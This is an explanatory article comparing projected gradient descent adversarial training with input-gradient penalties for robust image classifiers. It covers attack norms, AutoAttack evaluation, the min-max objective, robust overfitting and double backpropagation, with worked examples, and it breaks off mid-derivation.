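# Projected gradient ascent and input-gradient penalties for training robust image classifiers: robustness against clean accuracy

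## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. In image classification, where a program assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy imperceptibly shifted the pixels of a panda photograph, and the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint this example.

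Researchers have two main ways to train a classifier that is harder to fool. They can train it on perturbed images, which projected gradient descent (PGD) generates anew at every training step, or they can train it on ordinary images and add a penalty for being too sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Comparing the two methods requires defined terms and an agreed test.

### What a classifier computes

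A digital image is a list of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A convolutional network turns that list into a score for each category. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on grey 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. Its first layer slides 32 filters across the image, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights. At every position, the filter multiplies the nine pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. Each filter thus produces a new 28-by-28 map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. An activation function (here the ReLU) then sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. A second round with 64 filters leaves 64 maps of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers. The last layer takes ten weighted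 sums of these numbers, one for each kind of garment. These sums are the scores, or logits, and the garment with the highest score is the network's answer. Most robustness research uses far deeper and wider networks that rely on the same operations.

Training usually measures how wrong the scores are with the cross-entropy loss. This loss first converts the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If y is the correct category, the loss is −log p_y. A network that gives the correct category a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Over many images, training differentiates the loss with respect to every weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

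An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. The result is called the input gradient. It has one entry for every pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Shifting the pixels along this gradient raises the loss, and once the loss is high enough, the classifier scores a wrong category above the right one.

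Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect of such faint shifts to the number of pixels. If a weighted sum has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum increases it by εmn. Because n runs into the thousands, these small changes can add up to a large one even when ε is small. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its contributions mostly cancel.

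### Norms, radii and the sign of the gradient

A perturbation δ is also a list of numbers, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker may change every value by up to ε at once. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

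For a small perturbation the loss changes by approximately g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the input gradient. Suppose an image has only three pixels, with gradient (2, −3, 6), and the radius is 0.01. The best moves under each norm are these:

| Pixel | Gradient | Best ℓ∞ move | Rise in loss | Best ℓ2 move | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.01 | 0.02 | +0.0029 | 0.006 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.0043 | 0.013 |
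| 3 | 6 | +0.01 | 0.06 | +0.0086 | 0.051 |
| Total | | | 0.11 | | 0.07 |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, changing one pixel does not restrict how far the others can change. The attacker therefore moves each pixel as far as the limit allows, upward where its gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. The size of each gradient entry affects only how much the move adds to the gain, which totals ε(|2| + |−3| + |6|) = 0.01 × 11. The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so the ℓ∞ attacker gains ε‖g‖₁. Under the ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The attacker gains the most by changing the pixels in proportion to the gradient, for a gain of ε‖g‖₂, or 0.01 × 7.

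In each case, the norm that measures the gain is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The dual norm of g is the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states the general result that, to first order, an attack of radius ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear near the image, which is exact only for infinitely small perturbations.

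The ℓ∞ move in the table is the "fast gradient sign method", an attack proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues. One step of it made one of their convolutional networks misclassify 87.15 percent of the test images in a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The PGD attack takes several shorter steps, recomputing the gradient each time and projecting the image back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. The "D" stands for "descent", but the procedure is projected gradient ascent because it increases the loss.

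### Testing a network by attacking it

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius, so an image does not count if even one of those perturbations causes a misclassification.

Research in this area mostly uses two datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 categories. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, adopted the already customary ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. An image file usually stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps, about 3 percent of the range.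 The leaderboard also has an ℓ2 category for CIFAR-10 with radius 0.5. This limit is much tighter than it looks, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74.

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation radius at which it was measured. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that PGD-trained networks with the same architecture reach 46.95 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, 33.30 percent at 12/255 and 11.48 percent at 32/255. Random guessing would score 10 percent.

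An attack at radius 8/255 sometimes changes an image's true category, although the customary radii are meant to be small enough to prevent this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and some no longer matched their labels. From this small trial, they estimated that human accuracy under attack levels off near 90 percent, so the realistic ceiling on CIFAR-10 is closer to 90 percent than to 100.

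Computing robust accuracy exactly is impractical for any network of useful size. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means that the computation needed for an exact answer grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Testers instead attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. Finding an allowed perturbation that changes a correct answer proves that the image is not robust, but failing to find one does not prove that it is, because a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how close the bound is depends on the quality of the attack.

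Evaluators can weaken a robustness test, even by accident, by choosing a poor step size for the attack. The usual solution is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four.

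- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls.
- Targeted Auto-PGD follows the same scheme but aims at nine wrong categories in turn, and it climbs a different function, the difference of logits ratio.
- Targeted FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the network per image, and keeps those that help.

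The second loss function is needed because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish. When a network gives the right category a probability very near 1, the gradient shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant causes this without changing the network's answers. The difference of logits ratio is unaffected by such scaling because it divides one gap between scores by another, so the constant cancels. Croce and Hein found the effect in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left 79.67 percent of test images correctly classified and the full suite left 40.22 percent. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, can also succeed where a gradient-based attack fails. Against a network by Xiao and colleagues, it brought accuracy down to 20.44 percent on its own, while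 FAB did not lower accuracy.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic networks. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one of them, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. It fell from 47.04 to 44.04 percent for a PGD-trained network by Madry and colleagues, and from 31.4 percent to zero for a network by Pang and colleagues. A common cause of the larger drops is gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. Errors this large mean that a comparison based on a weak attack can easily rank the less robust of two training methods higher.

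AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The RobustBench paper reported that the top CIFAR-10 entry on its leaderboard had 66.58 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56 percent when another attack was added, a reassuringly small difference. The leaderboard excludes some kinds of network, such as those with zero gradients or random components, because these tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. Within those limits AutoAttack has held up well, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool.

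### Comparing networks on two axes

Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. Among the CIFAR-10 entries that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected from RobustBench, the most robust reaches 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 percent clean accuracy. Comparisons therefore include both accuracies for every network, because a gain in one may come from a loss in the other.

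Clean and robust accuracy sometimes rank two networks the same way. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports results for two variants of adversarial training, AWP and SOVR, on the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories and is harder than CIFAR-10, AWP reaches 54.10 percent clean and 25.16 percent robust accuracy, against 52.10 and 24.30 for SOVR. AWP is better on both measures, so it is preferable whichever one matters more to the reader. On CIFAR-10, AWP has higher robust accuracy (50.09 against 49.40) but lower clean accuracy (81.11 against 81.90). Averaging the two accuracies doesn't settle which network is better, because the arithmetic mean is slightly higher for SOVR and the harmonic mean is higher for AWP. Each average weights clean against robust accuracy in a way the reader may not agree with.

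A better way to settle a split result is to train more networks. Most robust training methods have a strength setting, such as the radius of the training perturbations or the weight of a penalty. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, varied such a setting on two CIFAR-10 architectures, and on both a higher value lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. Training one method at many strengths and plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy gives a trade-off curve. Where one method's curve lies above another's, it gives more robustness at the same clean accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues drew such curves for several training methods, but with vulnerability to attack in place of robust accuracy. One network from each method is not enough to compare the curves, because a split result may only mean that the experimenters chose different strengths.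 If one network is better on both measures, that is stronger evidence for its method, but the other method may have been badly tuned.

The dispute between the two training methods is whether training must search for the worst perturbation or only keep the input gradient small, and it depends on how accurate the first-order formula is. Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation within the radius, and the formula estimates the resulting increase in loss as ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. If the formula is accurate out to the full radius, training can skip the search, because shrinking the gradient at the original image weakens every allowed perturbation. If the loss curves sharply within the 8/255 radius, a small gradient at the original image does not guarantee robustness near the edge.

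## The case for searching for the worst perturbation

At every training step, PGD training attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. It does not assume that the loss is linear within the perturbation radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, and most of the arguments for it come from that paper.

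### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x with correct categories y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, in which an attacker chooses the perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

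When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct category a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the inner maximum for an image is below this value, no perturbation within the radius can cause a misclassification. This guarantee requires the true maximum, but PGD only estimates it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats PGD training as an approximation whose quality depends on the strength of the training attack, the number of random restarts, the geometry of the perturbations and the capacity of the network.

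### The algorithm

Under an ℓ∞ limit, one training step on a batch of images runs as follows.

1. For each image x, draw a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g of the loss at the perturbed image x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, so that every pixel value moves by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: cut any entry of δ that exceeds ε back to ε, and any entry below −ε back to −ε. Keep the pixel values themselves between 0 and 1.
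5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Hold δ fixed, differentiate the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, average over the batch, and move the weights a little way against that gradient.

Lines 2 to 5 are the PGD attack. It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. The textbook projected gradient method adds a multiple of the gradient, whereas PGD under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the signs of its entries. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this is equivalent to the textbook method with a step size that depends on the current gradient. Mądry and colleagues preferred signs because they make the step size easier to choose.

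For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. Together, these steps can move a pixel by 14/255, almost the full width of the allowed interval. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would start from a new random point anyway.

### Two steps by hand

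In a small example, a linear classifier sorts two-pixel images into two categories. The correct category's score exceeds the other score by s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.4, so the classifier is right when s is positive. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−s)). Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both increase the loss, so the sign of the input gradient is (−, +) everywhere. The example uses the image (0.50, 0.40), a radius of 0.10 and a step size of 0.07.

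| Stage | Pixels | Perturbation | Score gap s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0.50, 0.40) | (0, 0) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Random start | (0.52, 0.35) | (+0.02, −0.05) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| After step 1 | (0.45, 0.42) | (−0.05, +0.02) | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.38, 0.49) | (−0.12, +0.09) | −0.24 | 0.82 |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.40, 0.49) | (−0.10, +0.09) | −0.18 | 0.79 |

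The second step takes the first pixel 0.12 below its original value, so the projection returns it to the limit of 0.10. The second pixel is still within the limit, and the projection leaves it unchanged. The score gap is now negative, which means the attack has succeeded.

The weight update then uses the attacked image (0.40, 0.49). With a learning rate of 0.1, it changes the weights from (3, −2) to about (3.02, −1.97) and the constant from −0.4 to about −0.35. The loss on the attacked image falls from 0.79 to 0.75.

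This search is unnecessary for a linear classifier. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so a single step of length ε from the original image reaches the worst point, (0.40, 0.50). Further steps can help only if the gradient changes as the image moves.

### Why training can differentiate at the perturbed image

Line 6 treats δ as a constant, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies this. Write φ(θ) for the inner maximum on one image. If the loss is continuously differentiable in the weights and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

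∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The worst perturbation shifts as the weights change, but δ* already maximizes the loss, so a slight shift doesn't increase the loss to first order. For losses that are convex in the weights, as with linear classifiers, *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that the update is sound even when several perturbations tie for the maximum, because it is a step of subgradient descent, a form of gradient descent for functions with kinks.

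Deep networks violate the theorem's conditions. ReLU and max-pooling put kinks in the loss, although Mądry and colleagues note that training should practically never land exactly on one. PGD may also stop at a local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to functions with kinks but still requires an exact maximiser, and notes that a suboptimal point can give a useless update direction. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update at least lowers the worst loss there. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply and relies on the method's good results in practice.

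Ties cause a less obvious problem. When several perturbations attain the maximum, φ changes at the largest of the rates at which the loss changes under each of them. Suppose two perturbations tie, with weight gradients a = (1, 1) and b = (−2, 1). Moving the weights along −a lowers the loss under a's perturbation at a rate of 2 but raises it under b's at a rate of 1, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving along (0, −1) would lower the loss under both.

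Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that any maximiser with a nonzero gradient gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which the loss can rise whatever the learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on one adversarial example, since making a network less sensitive to that example can make it more sensitive to others.

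Exact ties are probably rare in a deep network, but near-ties may be common. Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that uses several adversarial examples. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, this update raised robustness faster early in training in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values across the batch). In networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and the theory does not explain why. The counterexample invalidates a proof that PGD training is sound, but it does not show that practitioners should abandon it.

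Even perfect attacks would not guarantee that training converges. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear classifier and an attacker who take turns giving their best response to each other may never converge, even though a robust equilibrium exists. PGD training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, so the proof covers an idealised version of it.

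### The argument for a search

Advocates of the search start from the definition of robust accuracy, which depends on the worst allowed perturbation. Supporters of gradient penalties accept this definition too.

The argument also requires the loss to be nonlinear inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues found harmful perturbations with a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, although the first-order formula predicts that such perturbations lower the loss. Their larger PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 56.1 percent of test images after a single signed step of length 8/255, but 45.8 percent after 20 smaller steps. If the loss had been linear out to that radius, the extra steps would not have reduced accuracy further.

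More recent measurements show that the gradient changes direction during an attack. Durgule compared the gradients at successive PGD steps on two small classifiers of clothing images, using a radius of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025. The cosine similarity between two gradients is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for a network trained at radius 0.1 and 0.198 for one trained at 0.2. However, these radii are several times the customary 8/255, and curvature matters less over short distances. Mądry and colleagues observed that at small radii the loss is often linear enough for one step to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

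If the loss curves as the image is perturbed, the gradient at the clean image doesn't determine how much. Let t be the distance from the clean image as a fraction of the radius, and compare the losses 0.1 + 0.2t and 0.1 + 0.2t + 2t². Both have the same value and slope at t = 0, but at the edge, where t = 1, the first is 0.3 and the second is 2.3. Training that measures only the value and slope at the clean image cannot distinguish them. Random perturbations would reach other points, but they seldom come near the worst one. PGD follows the gradient to points where the loss is high, and training then lowers the loss at those points.

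The last premise is that the search works well enough. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses for each image were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks.

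This evidence is suggestive, but runs of one algorithm can agree because they all miss the same maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist. Using 20 starts instead of one also lowered their MNIST network's robust accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2 to 90.4 percent. The conjecture was roughly right for their CIFAR-10 network, whose measured robust accuracy fell by only three points under AutoAttack.

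Mądry and colleagues also found that PGD training needs large networks, because a boundary that keeps whole regions around the images apart is more complicated than one that separates only the images. Their smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn the digits from ordinary images. Under PGD training it assigned every image to the same category. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider had these effects:

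| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Widening the network raised its clean accuracy far more than its robust accuracy. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the best recent networks are far more robust.

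### Whether PGD finds the maximum

Critics correctly object that the inner maximisation is non-concave, so PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Recent work has measured how much PGD misses.

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, compared PGD with an exact or near-exact solver on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using a small ReLU network with 57 percent clean accuracy. They measured the margin, which is the correct category's score minus the score of a chosen wrong category. At a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, the lowest margin PGD found averaged 0.204 above the true minimum. Their own solver, which encodes each ReLU exactly, came within 0.003. PGD took an average of 0.002 seconds per image, while the exact solver often exceeded a limit of 2,500 seconds.

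The gap shows that PGD often stops short of the optimum, but not how many vulnerable images it misses. Li and colleagues counted a PGD result as valid only if the attack caused a misclassification, which it did for 42 percent of the images. PGD had already shown those images to be vulnerable, so finding a lower margin would not have changed the result. Some of the remaining 58 percent may have been robust. The gap matters more for training, because the weight update depends on which perturbation the attack returns.

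*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) identifies one reason PGD stalls. When the gradient points towards a target outside the allowed region, the projection keeps pulling the image back. Because the steps have a fixed length, the image can jump back and forth between two points on the boundary. Once PGD returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path, so additional steps cannot help. Stopping at the first repeat gave exactly the same robustness estimate with up to 96 percent less computation. A cycle does not prove that the image is robust, because PGD might still find an adversarial example from another starting point.

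The same study suggests that the shortfall is usually small in practice. Most successful attacks took fewer than ten steps, although some images needed thousands. On ImageNet, fixed-step PGD typically came within 1 percent of the robust accuracy measured with RobustBench's full set of attacks. A seven-step training attack will therefore miss some harmful perturbations, but probably only a minority. Durgule likewise found that the average loss levelled off within 20 steps, but this does not show that PGD had found the worst perturbation, because the loss can also level off when PGD is cycling or has reached a local maximum.

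Exact verification checks the finished networks more directly. A complete verifier either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the answer or finds one that does. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), such verifiers often find PGD-trained networks strongly robust, so an imperfect search can still produce real robustness. But this evidence comes from small networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a large gap remains between the networks researchers can fully verify and most of those in use.

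Another criticism is that even a perfect search could miss a perturbation that causes an error, because PGD maximises cross-entropy while robust accuracy counts wrong answers. Suppose one perturbation gives three categories the probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0, with the correct category first each time. The first has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, so a perfect search would select it, but only the second causes an error.

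Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, link the limited robustness of existing methods to this substitution of a loss for the error count. They propose that attacker and defender should optimise different quantities. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also keep the search and change only the attacker's objective, to one that never exceeds the error count. This let them prove that the inner PGD loop converges in two-layer networks.

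Changing the loss can also make an adversarially trained network more robust, without a stronger search. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) left the attack unchanged in several fast training methods and replaced the loss used to update the weights. The new loss adds a penalty on how far the perturbation moves the network's scores, and robustness improved significantly. The method still uses a perturbed image at every step.

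### Robust overfitting

A search for the worst perturbations of the training images can succeed and still leave the network vulnerable on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, further PGD training lowers the worst-case loss on the training images but raises it on the test images, which they called robust overfitting. Deep networks trained in the ordinary way show little overfitting of this kind, and practitioners usually train them for as long as they can.

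The turning point in their CIFAR-10 experiment came soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Robust accuracy jumped to 56.8 percent and then declined to 48.6 percent by the end. The same pattern appeared on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Dataset | Limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
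|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping: keeping the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on the size of the weights, and data augmentation such as masking parts of images or blending pairs of them. None of these clearly improved on early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, although the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

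The best values in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Rice and colleagues chose them using the test images. A fair procedure would choose the stopping point on separate validation images. This bias is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points on CIFAR-10, let alone 23 on ImageNet.

Robust overfitting affects any comparison that uses PGD training as the baseline. With early stopping, PGD training matched the robust accuracy reported for TRADES, a later variant of adversarial training that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. If another method beats PGD training by a few points, the reason may therefore be that the baseline was trained for too long.

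## The case for penalising the input gradient

A gradient penalty removes the inner search. The network trains on the ordinary images, and the penalty adds a term to each image's loss that grows with the norm of the input gradient g. Minimising the sum should produce a network that classifies the images correctly and whose loss changes slowly as the pixels change.

### An old idea about generalisation

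The penalty is about 25 years older than PGD training and was invented to improve generalisation rather than to defend against attacks. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) wanted character-recognition networks to do better on characters outside the training set. They reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output, so they added a term to the training loss that depends on the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. They called the method double backpropagation. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards from the loss through the network's layers, and the extra term requires a further backward pass through the first one. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) reported significant improvements on several architectures and test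 sets, especially for architectures that already performed well. The method also produced smaller weights.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, connected the penalty to attacks by showing that a first-order approximation turns the min-max objective into a gradient penalty. They wrote down this objective two years before Mądry and colleagues made it standard. Their experiments measured only clean error and error under random noise. On MNIST the method cut one network's clean error from 0.94 to 0.78 percent, and on CIFAR-10 it cut another's from 12.93 to 12.28 percent. Error under strong Gaussian noise fell from 2.42 to 1.29 percent on MNIST, but only from 16.88 to 16.80 percent on CIFAR-10. These results support using the penalty for Drucker and Le Cun's original aim more than for robustness to attack, since random noise seldom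 comes near the worst perturbation.

A year later, Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016) extended the approach to any penalty on the input gradient, with a training algorithm that needs little computation. In *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, they also argued that several earlier forms of adversarial training were special cases of their objective. One was the method of Lyu and colleagues, which in practice trained on images perturbed by a single gradient step.

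Ororbia and colleagues trained fully connected networks (in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer) on MNIST, then attacked them by moving each pixel by 0.1 according to the sign of the network's own gradient. The attack cut accuracy from 97.99 to 10.83 percent without a penalty, and from 98.83 to 83.74 percent with an ℓ1 gradient penalty. With an ℓ1 penalty on the weights instead, accuracy under attack was 30.05 percent. The gain from the gradient penalty is large, but a single gradient step is a weak attack and MNIST is an easy dataset.

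### Transferred attacks and human judgements

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) did the most to present double backpropagation as a defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a squared ℓ2 penalty to train small networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST, greyscale SVHN house numbers, and notMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces.

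Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy, and with adversarial training, which used the fast gradient sign method at radius 0.3 and averaged the clean and attacked losses. They included no PGD-trained network in the comparison. They set the penalty's strength to the value that gave the best accuracy on transferred attacks, among those that left the network at least 97 percent as accurate on unmodified validation images.

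A transferred attack uses an image perturbed to fool one network against another. The penalised networks resisted such attacks well on all three datasets. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to its training radius of 0.3, but the penalty generally did better beyond it. On SVHN, a network trained with both defences was the most robust to attacks on itself and to most transferred attacks. But no network withstood images perturbed to fool a penalised one.

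The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that many of the perturbed images had begun to look like another category, so the network's answer was not clearly a mistake. To check, they showed 11 people images that two targeted attacks had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. The table gives the share of images for which people agreed with the wrong answer, and the share for which they found the mistake reasonable because the answer was plausible or the image was unrecognisable.

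| Dataset and judgement | Gradient penalty | Ordinary | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: people agreed | 16.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST: reasonable mistake | 41.8% | 26.0% | 23.5% |
| SVHN: people agreed | 46.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| SVHN: reasonable mistake | 81.5% | 63.3% | 25.4% |

The differences favour the penalty, but the study was a small pilot. The gaps between ordinary and penalised networks in the rate of unreasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The penalised networks in this part used a variant of the penalty. The study also left out adversarially trained networks, so it does not show whether their mistakes would have been equally convincing.

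Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty raises robustness at least as much as adversarial training. This holds for the transferred one-step attacks they emphasised, when the comparison is with a network adversarially trained on one-step attacks. Researchers now define robust accuracy against attackers who can use the network's own gradients, and the paper's results support the penalty much less on that measure.

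### The penalty for a fixed radius

Lyu and colleagues derived their penalty by replacing the loss in the inner maximisation with its first-order approximation. For an attacker limited to radius ε, with perturbation v, the inner problem becomes

max_{‖v‖ ≤ ε} [ L(x) + g·v ] = L(x) + ε‖g‖_*

where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of the input gradient. The maximum now has an exact formula, and training can minimise the right-hand side directly. The penalty is unsquared, and its weight is the radius itself.

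The penalty is therefore ε‖g‖₁ for an ℓ∞ limit and ε‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 limit. Under an ℓ1 limit, which restricts the total size of the changes, the attacker puts the whole change into the most sensitive pixel, and the penalty is ε times the largest absolute gradient entry. Lyu and colleagues preferred ℓ2 because the ℓ1 penalty does not treat all directions alike. Most later tests use an ℓ∞ limit, which matches the ℓ1 penalty.

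We can check the approximation on a linear classifier with two pixels. Suppose the correct category's score exceeds the other's by s = 2x₁ − x₂, and the image is (0.6, 0.2), so that s = 1. The loss log(1 + exp(−s)) is 0.313. The input gradient is −1/(1 + e) times the weights (2, −1), or about (−0.538, 0.269), and its ℓ1 norm is 0.807. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces s by 3ε.

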